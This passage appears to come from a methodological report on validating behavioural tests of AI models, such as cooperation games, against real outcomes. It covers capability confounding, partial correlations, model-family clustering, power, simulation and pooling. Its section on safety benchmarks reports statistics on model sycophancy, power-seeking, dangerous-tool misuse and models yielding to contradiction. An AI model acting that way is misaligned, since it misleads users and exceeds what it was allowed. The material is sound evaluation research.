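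Epoch AI warns that these correlations are based on few models, and that developers and testers chose which models to run on which benchmarks. Some pairs of benchmarks have only five models in common. With five unrelated models, an observed correlation of 0.73 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.43 to 0.98.

The range of release dates in a sample also affects how closely measures agree. One measure in the database, of how long a task models can complete, covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank models that far apart in the same order. Another benchmark covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings could more easily differ from those of other tests. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) built its own capability score and found a rank correlation of 0.88 between that score and release date across 757 models. Two measures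 that each had that correlation with release date would correlate at about 0.77 with each other even if nothing else connected them.

Adjusting for release date weakens the shared factor but does not remove it. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), the leading factor explained 74.5 per cent of the variance shared by a set of benchmarks, and 59.6 per cent after the researchers adjusted every benchmark for release date. That drop of 14.9 points fell short of the threshold they had set in advance. When they counted each base model once instead of counting every configuration, the drop was 24.1 points, which met the threshold.

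In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined what drives the shared factor, using more than 4,000 models from Hugging Face's public leaderboard. They fitted *structural equation models*, which treat scores as noisy signs of unobserved abilities. Their preferred version has one general ability and a separate ability for each of the six benchmarks. General ability rose steadily with the number of parameters, and the slope varied little across their analyses (a reliability of 0.97, where 1 would mean no variation). For raw scores, the reliability was 0.53.

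After Hardy and colleagues accounted for general ability, larger models were no better at following precise instructions, and the remaining differences came almost entirely from how developers had tuned the models. Cooperation may follow the same pattern if post-training determines it. But instruction-following is a skill, and none of the six benchmarks measures how models treat other players.

Differences in benchmark scores that remain after removing the general factor may also depend on the developer. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* removes the dominant dimension from 39 benchmarks and labels what is left "Claudiness", after Anthropic's models. A study that adjusts only for general capability could therefore still pick up a difference between Anthropic's models and other developers' models, as cooperation rates do.

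### Behavioural scores that track capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond capability. They scored the capability of 26 chat models using the weighted combination of 12 standard benchmarks that varied most across the models, then correlated this capability score with each safety score. They oriented every safety score so that higher meant safer.

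| Safety benchmark | What it measures | Rank correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ETHICS | Recognising ordinary moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| BBQ (ambiguous questions) | Avoiding stereotyped answers | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text adventures | −0.50 |
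| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

Ren and colleagues call the use of capability gains as evidence of safety "safetywashing". The tests that tracked capability most closely measured knowledge, while tests of how a model tends to behave had lower or negative correlations with capability. They treat any correlation below 0.40 as low, including negative ones. This suits their purpose, since capability gains can't pass for safety gains on a test where scores fall as capability rises. In a validity study, however, a correlation of −0.67 with capability is as much a confound as one of 0.67. With 26 unrelated models, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of −0.67 runs from about −0.84 to −0.38.

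How researchers score a behaviour can matter as much as which behaviour they choose. Ren and colleagues measured calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, in two ways. The Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.96, because it also rewards being right, while the other score correlated at 0.20. Researchers can likewise score cooperation by the share of cooperative moves, which takes little skill, or by the points a model earns in the game, which also depend on skill.

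Those 26 models are now old, and later studies have had mixed results. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a correlation of −0.45 between capability and scores on a misalignment test in 21 models. With 19 newer models added, the correlation across all 40 weakened to −0.16, and among the new models alone it was 0.07. The difference between the older and newer models may be due to chance, since its p-value is about 0.11 if the models are treated as unrelated.

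*Safety, or Just Capability?* reports that the correlations between capability and safety within single organisations varied in sign and averaged close to zero. Organisations still differed in safety after the researchers adjusted for capability, and this held when they left out any one organisation. This is better evidence for a developer effect than Affonso's result, which disappears when Anthropic is left out.

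*PropensityBench* (2025) tests whether models misuse dangerous tools and reports that their tendency to do so is largely separate from capability. Its main examples are two highly rated models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the highest misuse scores, while Claude 4 Sonnet's misuse score was much lower than those of most models rated above it. The paper measured capability by LMArena rating, which may reflect a model's manner as well as its competence.

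Capability can't fully explain safety scores. Dementaviciute and colleagues cite a 2026 study of 56 benchmarks in which safety tests meant to measure the same concept often agreed only weakly. Because results vary this much, researchers can't infer how closely a cooperation score tracks capability from a general rule or a test's name, and each study has to measure it in its own panel of models. Affonso says that cooperation cannot be inferred from capability benchmarks, but he doesn't report the correlation between the two, and the frontier models in his study did cooperate more.

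### What is left after adjusting for capability

The *partial correlation* measures how closely two scores are related once a straight-line adjustment has removed the effect of a third. For predictor x, criterion y and capability c it is

r(xy·c) = [r(xy) − r(xc) r(yc)] / √{[1 − r(xc)²] [1 − r(yc)²]}

Suppose cooperation and finishing correlate at 0.6, and each correlates at 0.7 with capability. Their partial correlation, controlling for capability, is then (0.6 − 0.7²) / (1 − 0.7²) = 0.11 / 0.51 = 0.22. For an 80 per cent chance of detection, a study needs about 20 unrelated models if the correlation is 0.6, and about 167 if the partial correlation is 0.22. The second number comes from the earlier formula with one model added for the control, n = (2.80 / z)² + 4. A study of 41 unrelated models would have only about a 27 per cent chance of detecting the partial correlation.

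The result is very sensitive to the correlations with capability, as the next table shows for an unadjusted correlation of 0.6.

| Correlation of both measures with capability | Partial correlation | Models needed for 80% power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 35 |
| 0.6 | 0.38 | 54 |
| 0.7 | 0.22 | 167 |
| 0.77 | 0.00 | no number is enough |
| 0.8 | −0.11 | 634 |

With 41 unrelated models, an observed correlation of 0.7 with capability has a 95% confidence interval from 0.50 to 0.83, which covers the values in every row of the table. Two studies of the same question could therefore reach opposite conclusions about cooperation because their estimates of the correlation with capability differed.

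For a buyer who wants a forecast, the relevant figure is *incremental prediction*, which is how much the test score improves a forecast based on what the buyer already knows. In this example, capability alone accounts for 49 per cent of the variance in finishing rates. Adding cooperation raises that to 51 per cent and reduces the typical forecasting error by about 2 per cent. Cooperation alone would account for 36 per cent, so the cooperation test looks useful only to someone with no capability score, and capability scores are free to look up for most models.

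### Noisy controls leave confounding behind

Adjustment removes only as much confounding as the control variable captures. Westfall and Yarkoni's *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (2016) illustrates this with simulated data in which hot weather increases both ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths. Sales and deaths correlated at 0.49 over 120 days. Adjusting for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02, but adjusting for people's ratings of how hot it felt reduced it only to 0.33. The ratings were noisy, with a *reliability* of 0.40, meaning that 40 per cent of their variance reflected the real temperature. In 92 per cent of 10,000 repetitions, ice cream sales appeared to predict deaths "over and above" the heat ratings.

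More data make this mistake more likely, because leftover confounding is more likely to be statistically significant in a larger sample. When a confounder like capability explains the whole association, Westfall and Yarkoni calculate false positive rates of 12 per cent for a sample of 30 with a reliability of 0.4, and 7 per cent with a reliability of 0.8, instead of the intended 5. For a sample of 3,000 with weaker associations, the rates are 48 and 16 per cent. A panel of 30 models gives fewer false positives mainly because it has little power to detect any association, and its estimates are still too high. In one of Westfall and Yarkoni's examples, with a sample of 100, the average estimate of a true partial correlation of 0.01 was 0.22.

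If the reliability of the capability score is ρ, the corrected partial correlation is

[ρ r(xy) − r(xc) r(yc)] / √{[ρ − r(xc)²] [ρ − r(yc)²]}

In the example with correlations of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7, correcting for a capability score reliability of 0.82 reduces the partial correlation from 0.22 to almost zero. The original 0.22 could therefore be due entirely to capability that the score failed to capture.

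Published figures give a rough estimate of the reliability. The score in *The Price of Intelligence* correlates with Epoch AI's index at 0.93 across 504 models. If the two measure the same thing equally well, both have a reliability of 0.93, and the partial correlation becomes 0.15. The true reliability is probably lower, because the two scores draw on some of the same benchmarks and share their errors. For a single benchmark, Epoch AI's median correlation of 0.73 is a better guide, and using it gives a partial correlation of −0.22. The sign of the partial correlation therefore depends on whether the researcher controlled for a broad index or a single maths test.

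The noise in capability estimates also varies between models. Leaderboards test frontier models on more benchmarks, so in *The Price of Intelligence* the median standard error was 0.187 for the least capable fifth of models and 0.084 for the most capable fifth. Most cooperation studies rely on small open-weight models to reach their sample size, and controlling for capability will work worst in a panel of those models.

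Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models that include measurement error. A researcher with several capability benchmarks can estimate their reliability from the data. If only one benchmark is available, Westfall and Yarkoni suggest repeating the analysis for a range of assumed reliabilities and reporting how the conclusion changes.

### Few models can't carry many controls

With few models, adding every confounder to one regression can make the estimated effect of the measure imprecise. In Affonso's panel, developer and the frontier-or-cheaper split together account for 61 per cent of the variance in cooperation. Adjusting for both leaves 39 per cent from which to estimate the effect of cooperation, so the standard error of that effect is about 1.6 times as large as without the controls, unless they also explain much of the criterion. The two controls also use up seven of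 the 24 independent comparisons among the 25 models before date, size or capability is added. Irrelevant controls also increase the variance that a regression appears to explain. Ten columns of random numbers would on average account for 42 per cent of the variance across 25 models.

Control variables also overlap, since newer models tend to be larger and more capable. In the 58 models of *One Capability or Many?* with known training compute, adjusting for release date reduced the leading factor's share by 16.5 points. Adjusting for both date and compute reduced it by only 9.3 points, which the researchers attribute to the two variables splitting their shared variance. With a few dozen models, a regression can't reliably separate the effects of such variables, so its coefficients for date and capability mean little on their own.

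In a small panel, controlling for one broad capability index is usually better than controlling separately for size, compute and several benchmarks. Release date is a reasonable second control because it has no measurement error. It doesn't replace the index, since developers release large and small models in the same month.

### Designs that remove confounding before the analysis

Comparing models released around the same time reduces the influence of release date without a statistical control. Suppose cooperation and finishing each correlate at 0.7 with release date and are otherwise unrelated. They would then correlate at 0.49 with each other. In a panel whose release dates were half as spread out, the same trends would produce a correlation of about 0.19.

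Matching can cover more than date. GPT-5 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all came out in the second half of 2025, belong to their developers' cheaper lines, and played the same opponents in Affonso's study. Their cooperation rates were 6.3, 39.8 and 56.8 per cent. Large differences between developers remain after matching on date, price tier and opponents, although here Google's model cooperated more than Anthropic's. But matching this closely leaves only three models, and a correlation needs many such groups. It also narrows the range of the panel, which tends to lower a correlation.

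Pairs of models that share weights control for more, because size and pretraining cancel out and developer usually does too. The researcher correlates the difference in cooperation within each pair with the difference in finishing rate. Affonso's panel includes three pairs that come close to this, each with a standard and a reasoning version. Their cooperation scores differ by only 0.5 points (Claude Haiku 4.5), 2.0 points (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 5.6 points (DeepSeek's V3 and R1), which is too little to show whether cooperation matters. Reasoning also raised strategic depth scores in all three pairs, and that alone might lead the reasoning versions to finish more projects.

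Researchers could get a better set of pairs by fine-tuning copies of the same base model to cooperate more or less, then checking that their benchmark scores haven't changed. They would then control which models cooperate, rather than relying on differences among the models that developers happened to release. The result would still need repeating on several unrelated base models, since twenty fine-tuned versions of one base model show only how that model responds.

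When these designs are not feasible, the researcher can report the estimate under several sets of controls. The table below is a constructed example with 41 unrelated models. Cooperation and finishing each correlate at 0.7 with capability, as before. Release date correlates at 0.5 with cooperation, 0.6 with finishing and 0.7 with capability.

| Controls | Correlation between cooperation and finishing | 95% interval |
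| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.60 | 0.36 to 0.77 |
| Release date | 0.43 | 0.14 to 0.66 |
| Capability | 0.22 | −0.10 to 0.49 |
| Release date and capability | 0.22 | −0.11 to 0.50 |

A study that reported only the second row could truthfully say that cooperation predicts finishing rates after controlling for release date. The four rows together show that this association depends on leaving capability out. Every interval would be wider if the models were related.

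The researcher should choose the sets of controls before seeing the criterion scores and give a reason for each variable. Date, size, developer and capability can each be included or left out, which makes 16 possible regressions. Reporting only the one that most favors the measure would provide little evidence about cooperation.

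## How many models and families a credible claim needs

Family terms, controls and effective numbers help researchers analyse a panel they already have. Researchers who haven't yet chosen their models can start from the claim and calculate how many models and families it needs. This takes a few minutes and often shows that the claim needs more families than developers have released.

### From the claim to a first number

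Suppose a company builds teams from open-weight models and wants to choose the models with a short cooperation test instead of weeks of trial projects. It claims that, among open-weight models from any developer, those with higher cooperation rates tend to finish more projects within budget. It also wants to use the test on next year's releases, so its sample needs models from enough developers to represent models it hasn't seen.

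Next, the company decides how strong a correlation would be useful, for example by asking how often the test would pick the better of two models. If both measures are roughly normal, the more cooperative model is also the better finisher with probability ½ + arcsin(r)/π. That probability is 60 per cent for a correlation of 0.3, 67 per cent for 0.5 and 75 per cent for 0.7, compared with 50 per cent by chance. A company that wants to be right two times in three needs a correlation of 0.5. It shouldn't base this target on the correlation found in an earlier small study, because significant estimates from such studies tend to be too high.

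It also needs low, middle and high values for the two intraclass correlations, from a pilot study or from published scores on similar measures.

Confounders can change what a study needs to measure. If the company would look up capability scores anyway, the study needs to measure how much cooperation adds to them. In the earlier example, detecting that took 167 unrelated models instead of 20.

For families of m models each, the number of models needed is the number of unrelated models, n, multiplied by a penalty for relatedness:

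N = n × [1 + ICC₁ × ICC₂ × (m − 1)]

With four models per family and intraclass correlations of 0.7 on both measures, the penalty is 1 + 0.49 × 3 = 2.47. The table lists the numbers needed for 80% power at the 5% level.

| True correlation | One model per family | Two per family | Four per family | Ten per family |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 85 families | 64 families, 127 models | 53 families, 210 models | 46 families, 460 models |
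| 0.5 | 29 families | 22 families, 44 models | 18 families, 72 models | 16 families, 157 models |
| 0.7 | 14 families | 11 families, 21 models | 9 families, 35 models | 8 families, 76 models |

The number of families is the main constraint. With these intraclass correlations, a family can provide no more information than about two unrelated models (1 / 0.49), however many members it has. A second model per family is often worth adding, but at a correlation of 0.5, going from four models per family to ten reduces the number of families needed by only two and requires 85 more models.

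If the company also wants to show that cooperation adds something to capability, it needs 167 unrelated models, or about 410 models in just over 100 families. Showing that the test is good enough to rely on also takes many models. To show that the correlation is above 0.5 when it is really 0.7, a study needs about 81 unrelated models, or 200 in 50 families, compared with 14 unrelated models to show that it is above zero.

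### What the approximation leaves out

The table assumes that families are unrelated and the same size, that the association is as strong between families as within them, that the scores have no noise, and that the researcher knows the intraclass correlations. Most departures from these assumptions raise the required numbers. One exception is an association that lies entirely between families, for which a correlation of 0.5 would take about 64 models instead of 72.

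Uneven family sizes reduce the effective sample size. With an intraclass correlation of 0.7, the 41 models in Kumar and colleagues' study would be equivalent to about 19 unrelated models if they were spread evenly over their 12 families. Because ten of the 41 are Qwen3 entries, the actual figure is 13.5.

Noise weakens the correlation a study observes. If 90 per cent of the variance in cooperation scores and 60 per cent of the variance in finishing rates is real, a true correlation of 0.5 will appear as about 0.37, and the number of unrelated models needed rises from 29 to 56. Doubling the runs on the criterion, here the finishing rate, would raise its reliability from 60 to 75 per cent and lower the number needed to 45. Extra runs on the criterion usually take more time and compute than extra runs on the predictor. In the study by Kumar and colleagues, the games were typically 67 times faster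 than the science projects and used 38 times fewer tokens.

The formula also relies on the normal distribution, which is too optimistic when there are few families. Researchers in education and political science have long argued about how many groups a mixed-effects regression needs. Maas and Hox (2005), in *Sufficient Sample Sizes for Multilevel Modeling*, found in simulations that having 50 or fewer groups biased group-level estimates. According to a Portland State University handout, standard errors will be too small with fewer than 50 groups and fewer than five cases in each. Most panels of AI models fall below both thresholds.

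Elff, Heisig and colleagues (2020), in *Multilevel Analysis with Few Clusters*, showed that much of this problem comes from default settings. They repeated a widely cited simulation from 2013, which had found that regressions with fewer than 20 countries were unreliable. With ordinary maximum likelihood and a normal distribution, 95% intervals for country-level effects contained the true value up to 17.8 percentage points less often than they should. Two changes corrected this almost completely, even with five countries:

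- *restricted* maximum likelihood, a fitting method that greatly reduces the tendency to underestimate the variance between groups
- a t-distribution with m − l − 1 degrees of freedom, where m is the number of groups and l the number of group-level predictors

Restricted maximum likelihood alone left 9.2 points of the error, and the t-distribution alone left 3.9 points. Some popular programs, including Stata and Mplus, use neither by default.

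The simulated countries had 500 people each and an intraclass correlation of about 0.1. An AI family may have two members and an intraclass correlation of 0.7, so the correction may not work as well there. Accurate intervals also don't give a study more power. Five families and one predictor leave three degrees of freedom, so the interval extends 3.18 standard errors on either side of the estimate instead of 1.96. Applying the same rule to the table above, with families as the groups, adds about two families to each row of the four-per-family column, raising the counts to 55, 20 and 11.

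### Simulating the study

A simulation can account for the real family sizes, the noise, the controls and the planned analysis together. The researcher chooses a true correlation, simulates many studies with it and counts how often the analysis detects it.

1. List the models in the planned panel and the family of each one. Choose the intraclass correlations ICC₁ and ICC₂, the correlation between families r_B and the correlation within families r_W. The overall correlation is r = r_B √(ICC₁ ICC₂) + r_W √[(1 − ICC₁)(1 − ICC₂)]. Setting r_B and r_W both to 0.5 makes r 0.5 as well if the two intraclass correlations are equal.
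2. For each family j, draw two independent standard normal numbers, A_j and B_j. The family's levels are u_j = √ICC₁ · A_j on the predictor and v_j = √ICC₂ · [r_B A_j + √(1 − r_B²) B_j] on the criterion.
3. For each model i, draw two more, C_ij and D_ij. Its departures from the family's levels are d_ij = √(1 − ICC₁) · C_ij and e_ij = √(1 − ICC₂) · [r_W C_ij + √(1 − r_W²) D_ij]. Its scores are X_ij = u_j + d_ij and Y_ij = v_j + e_ij.
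4. To include capability, draw a score K_ij with its own family and model parts and a variance of 1. Replace X_ij with λ₁K_ij + √(1 − λ₁²) X_ij, and Y_ij with λ₂K_ij + √(1 − λ₂²) Y_ij. The two measures now correlate with capability at λ₁ and λ₂, and r has become their partial correlation.
5. Add noise from the limited number of runs. For a measure with reliability ρ, add a normal number with variance (1 − ρ)/ρ to each score. Do the same to the capability score.
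6. Analyse the artificial data exactly as planned for the real data, with the same family terms, controls and test. Record whether the result is significant, how wide the interval is and whether the software reports a singular fit.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 at least 5,000 times. The power is the share of repetitions with a significant result.
8. Set r_B and r_W to zero and repeat. About 5 per cent of results should now be significant. If 15 per cent are, the analysis is wrong, and its power figure means nothing until the researcher has corrected it.
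9. Repeat with low, middle and high intraclass correlations, adding families until the power reaches 80 per cent.

The approximate formula can be used to check a simulation. For a true correlation of 0.5 in the panel of Kumar and colleagues, it gives a power of about 43 per cent if both intraclass correlations are 0.7 and 62 per cent if both are 0.5, compared with 93 per cent for unrelated models. A simulation without noise or controls should give similar figures. If it doesn't, either the code has an error or one of the formula's assumptions doesn't hold well enough for this panel.

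Simulations also have sampling error. With 1,000 repetitions, an estimated power of 80 per cent is uncertain by about 2.5 percentage points either way, and with 5,000 by about 1.1. The 2013 simulation that Elff and colleagues re-examined used 1,000 repetitions and started the random number generator from the same seed, 12345, for every number of countries, so the same chance errors recurred in each condition and looked like a systematic bias in the estimates. When Elff and colleagues gave each condition its own seed, the pattern disappeared.

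### Precision takes more models than power

A study with 80% power can show that a correlation is not zero and still leave its size very uncertain. To get an interval of about 0.1 either side of a correlation of 0.3, a researcher needs about 320 unrelated models, nearly four times as many as for 80% power. With four models per family and the intraclass correlations assumed above, the number rises to about 790, in nearly 200 families.

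Schönbrodt and Perugini (2013), in *At what sample size do correlations stabilize?*, looked at how a correlation changes as participants join a study one by one. In one set of questionnaire data, the correlation between two scales was 0.69 after 20 people and 0.26 after 274. They then simulated 100,000 growing samples for each of several true correlations and recorded the sample size from which the estimate stayed within a set distance of the true value.

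Schönbrodt and Perugini meant to measure that distance on Fisher's z scale, but a misplaced parenthesis in their code left the published table on the ordinary scale of correlations. Their corrected code, *corEvol*, gives results for both scales. On the ordinary scale, which they now prefer, the numbers barely change from the published ones. On the z scale, the sample needed is about 260 whatever the correlation. This report's table compares the corrected ordinary-scale figures with the other targets, assuming the models are unrelated.

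| True correlation | 80% power | 95% interval of ±0.1 | Stays within ±0.1 in 80% of studies | Stays within ±0.1 in 95% of studies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 85 | 320 | 215 | 405 |
| 0.5 | 29 | 219 | 145 | 276 |
| 0.7 | 14 | 103 | 66 | 129 |

They advised approaching 250 participants in typical psychology studies. Requiring a stable estimate is stricter than necessary for a study that reports only once, because the estimate must also stay stable at every larger sample size. The requirement suits a leaderboard that updates a validity correlation with each new release, although that correlation can also change because newer models behave differently.

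Correcting for measurement error doesn't reduce the required sample sizes. *At what sample size do latent variable correlations stabilize?* (2019) repeated the analysis for corrected correlations and found that typical studies needed close to 490 participants. The correction moves the estimate towards the true value on average but makes it less stable.

No panel of AI models will come near such figures, so a validity study has to report a wide interval and make only claims that hold across all of it. An observed correlation of 0.5 with an interval from 0.1 to 0.8 supports "cooperative models tend to finish more projects", but not a minimum cooperation score in a procurement rule.

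### How many developers there are

About a dozen developers make frontier models. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models, from 12 developers, that had probably taken at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, a threshold the EU's AI Act also uses. The list is dated and includes companies, such as Inflection, that no longer compete at the frontier. Epoch AI acknowledges in its *AI Companies Documentation* that it has no formal criteria for which companies are near the frontier, so any count depends on the definition. An October 2026 report on Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* page covers China's six leading AI firms. Adding OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Mistral would again make 12.

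A study with one model from each of 12 unrelated developers has at least 80% power only if the true correlation is about 0.73 or stronger. Epoch AI found a median correlation of about 0.73 between benchmarks, which are usually more closely related than a behavioural test and a real outcome.

Using every model from those developers barely lowers the smallest correlation a study can detect. Three of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list generate video, and the other 30 are spread unevenly across developers, with seven from OpenAI and five from Anthropic. If both measures have intraclass correlations of 0.7 within developers, the 30 are equivalent to about 12.6 unrelated models, and the smallest detectable correlation falls from 0.73 to 0.72.

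Open-weight models look much more plentiful. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 mainline open models. The newsletter Interconnects estimates that users upload 1,000 to 2,000 models to Hugging Face every day, and it selects about 50 of them a month for its roundups.

There are far fewer developers. Kumar and colleagues used models from nine, and Dementaviciute and colleagues also tested open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and the Korean company LG. Z.ai, Zyphra, Cohere and Poolside bring the count to 16. The true number is higher, perhaps 30 counting only developers that train their own general-purpose models, though nobody seems to have published a careful figure. It is also rising. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#22)*, report that a handful of mostly Chinese companies dominated open releases a year earlier, but that a growing range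 of organisations now publish models.

| Panel of open-weight models | Smallest correlation detectable with 80% power |
| --- | --- |
| 16 developers, one model each | 0.65 |
| 16 developers, four models each | 0.53 |
| 16 developers, unlimited models | 0.47 |
| 30 developers, four models each | 0.39 |

These figures again assume intraclass correlations of 0.7. A well-funded study of open-weight models could therefore detect a correlation of 0.4 or 0.5. Detecting a correlation of 0.3 would take 53 unrelated families, and today a researcher could reach that number only by counting successive generations from one developer as unrelated.

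### Choosing models for diversity

Because additional models from the same family add little information, the easiest improvement is to spread the same number of models over more developers. Dementaviciute and colleagues chose 15 models from nine developers in four countries, released between 2023 and 2026, with no more than three from any one developer. If both measures have intraclass correlations of 0.7 within developers, those 15 models are equivalent to about 10 unrelated models. By the same calculation, the 41 models of Kumar and colleagues, also from nine developers, are equivalent to about 9.

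A diverse panel supports a claim about models in general better than a larger panel dominated by one family does. But it can't show that the association holds among frontier models, because the diversity usually comes from including much weaker ones. Models in the persuasion study ranged from Meta's Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, with about a trillion. This wide range of capability makes confounding worse, so the researcher needs a capability score for every model.

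### Fine-tuning copies of one model

Fine-tuning copies of one base model removes confounding, as the previous section explained, and also provides enough models when few are available. For example, a researcher could make 80 copies of one open-weight model and fine-tune each on a randomly chosen number of examples of cooperative play, from none to 2,000. The study would have 80% power to detect a correlation of about 0.31.

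This design can support the claim that this training causes teams of this model to finish more projects, which no survey of released models can do. The training may also change other behaviour, such as the length of replies, so a second set of training examples in a different style would strengthen the claim that cooperation itself caused the improvement. The design can't show that a cooperation test will correctly rank models from different developers, because their differences in cooperation have other causes.

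A claim about models in general requires repeating the experiment on several base models, but this doesn't have to take more copies. Suppose the effect of ten extra points of cooperation varies between base models with a standard deviation of 3 points, and that 20 copies of one base measure its effect with a standard error of 2. For 80 copies of a single base, the software would report a standard error of 1, but the standard error would be about 3.2 if the result were used to estimate the average effect across bases. Using ten copies of each of eight bases would reduce it to about 1.5 with the same total number of copies.

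### Predicting across situations within one model

A researcher can also study a single model and treat each situation, instead of each model, as one data point. They could write 100 projects with different budgets, deadlines and partners, build a short game from each, and check whether one model's cooperation in the games predicts its budget-sharing in the full projects. The sample would be 100 situations, and writing more is easier than waiting for new developers.

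Models vary enough across situations for this to work. Kumar and colleagues scored cooperation from 0 to 1, and average scores differed by 0.52 between a game with a shared savings target and one in which the lowest effort sets everyone's payoff. A prompt that encouraged models to reason about other players' thinking moved scores by 0.035 towards cooperation. The standard deviation between model families was 0.084, much smaller than the gap between the two games.

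This design suits a company that has already chosen a model and wants to know where it will behave badly. It doesn't show which model to buy, because a model may share more in the situations where it also cooperates more in the game, even though models that cooperate more overall don't share more overall. Differences between situations can also confound the results, since an easy project may raise both scores.

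Comparing each model with itself can also reveal an effect that a correlation across six models could not. When Jittham contradicted six models' judgements of hotel reviews, all six then called more reviews genuine, by 4 to 15 points. (The published rates give an average rise of 11.2 points, although the paper reports 12.8.) If each model had been equally likely to move either way, the probability of all six moving in the same direction would have been 0.03. But the six came from only three developers, and if each developer counts as one independent unit, the probability rises to 0.25, so the result is strong evidence about those six models but weaker evidence about the industry.

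### Testing predictions on a left-out developer

A buyer who wants to judge a new developer's model can test how well the regression predicts results for developers it wasn't fitted on. The test is to fit the regression on all developers but one, predict the finishing rates of the omitted developer's models, and repeat this for every developer. Leaving out one model at a time is an easier test, because closely related models stay in the data.

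Epoch AI did something similar when it estimated training compute from benchmark scores. For held-out models whose compute was known, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average and 4.6 for DeepSeek-V2. It also held out the whole Llama 3 family, and the three estimates were then off by factors of about 2.1, 3.2 and 1.2. A user can act on the average error much more easily than on a correlation.

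The errors need a baseline, such as a prediction from capability alone or from the average of the other developers. The comparison should use the size of the errors, since correlating left-out predictions with actual results can mislead. If each developer has one model and the predictor is useless, so that the regression returns the average of the other developers, the predictions will correlate with the results at −1 because leaving out a high scorer lowers the average of the rest.

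With 12 developers there are only 12 such tests. Cooperation would have to beat the baseline in at least 10 of the 12 to reach the 5 per cent level, and this threshold is approximate because the regressions share most of their data. The design supports a claim about a new developer whose methods resemble those of the existing ones. It supports a claim about next year's models only if the researcher also fits the regression on older releases and predicts newer ones.

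### Pooling studies

Validity studies of AI models tend to reuse the same models, so combining them adds fewer new subjects than combining small medical trials, which each recruit different patients. For example, the panels of Kumar and colleagues and of Dementaviciute and colleagues both include Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-32B and Gemma 3 27B. Each panel includes models from nine developers, but together they cover only 13, because five developers appear in both.

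Standard pooling methods treat studies as independent even when they test the same models. Suppose two studies each measure the same association in the same 20 unrelated models. A standard meta-analysis would give the pooled estimate a standard error of 0.17 on the z scale. If the scores are nearly free of noise, the correct figure is 0.24, the same as for one study, because the second study only measures the same models again. The pooled interval would then be about 30 per cent too narrow.

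Pooling is still worthwhile when the studies publish scores for each model. The researcher can merge the scores into one dataset with one row per model, average repeated measurements and count each developer once. Repeated measurements reduce noise in the scores and show whether a result holds with a different prompt or grader, but only models from new developers add evidence about the population.

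### Bayesian estimates with stated priors

A Bayesian analysis can help when models are few because it can use evidence from outside the panel. Without such evidence, it gains little. Elff and colleagues re-analysed support for the European Union in 14 countries and found that intervals from restricted maximum likelihood with a t-distribution hardly differed from the Bayesian ones.

The table combines an observed correlation of 0.5 across 12 unrelated models with three priors, each a normal distribution on the z scale. The ordinary interval for that correlation is −0.10 to 0.83.

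| Prior | Range that holds 95% of the prior | Estimate after the data | 95% interval after the data | Probability that the true correlation exceeds 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sceptical (centre 0, SD 0.3) | −0.53 to 0.53 | 0.24 | −0.19 to 0.59 | 39% |
| Vague (centre 0, SD 0.6) | −0.83 to 0.83 | 0.40 | −0.15 to 0.76 | 65% |
| Optimistic (centre 0.5, SD 0.2) | 0.11 to 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.18 to 0.69 | 88% |

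The optimistic prior gives an interval above zero, but that prior already excluded zero before the study began. A researcher who reported only that row could present an assumption as a finding.

With its prior stated, the analysis can estimate the probability that the test is good enough to use, which is what a buyer is likely to want to know. The sceptical and vague rows suggest that with 12 models this probability is close to 50%. A Bayesian analysis has no information about developers that nobody has tested beyond what its prior supplies. If the prior comes from an earlier validity study, the researcher should check that the two panels don't share models, because any overlap would make the analysis count the same evidence twice.
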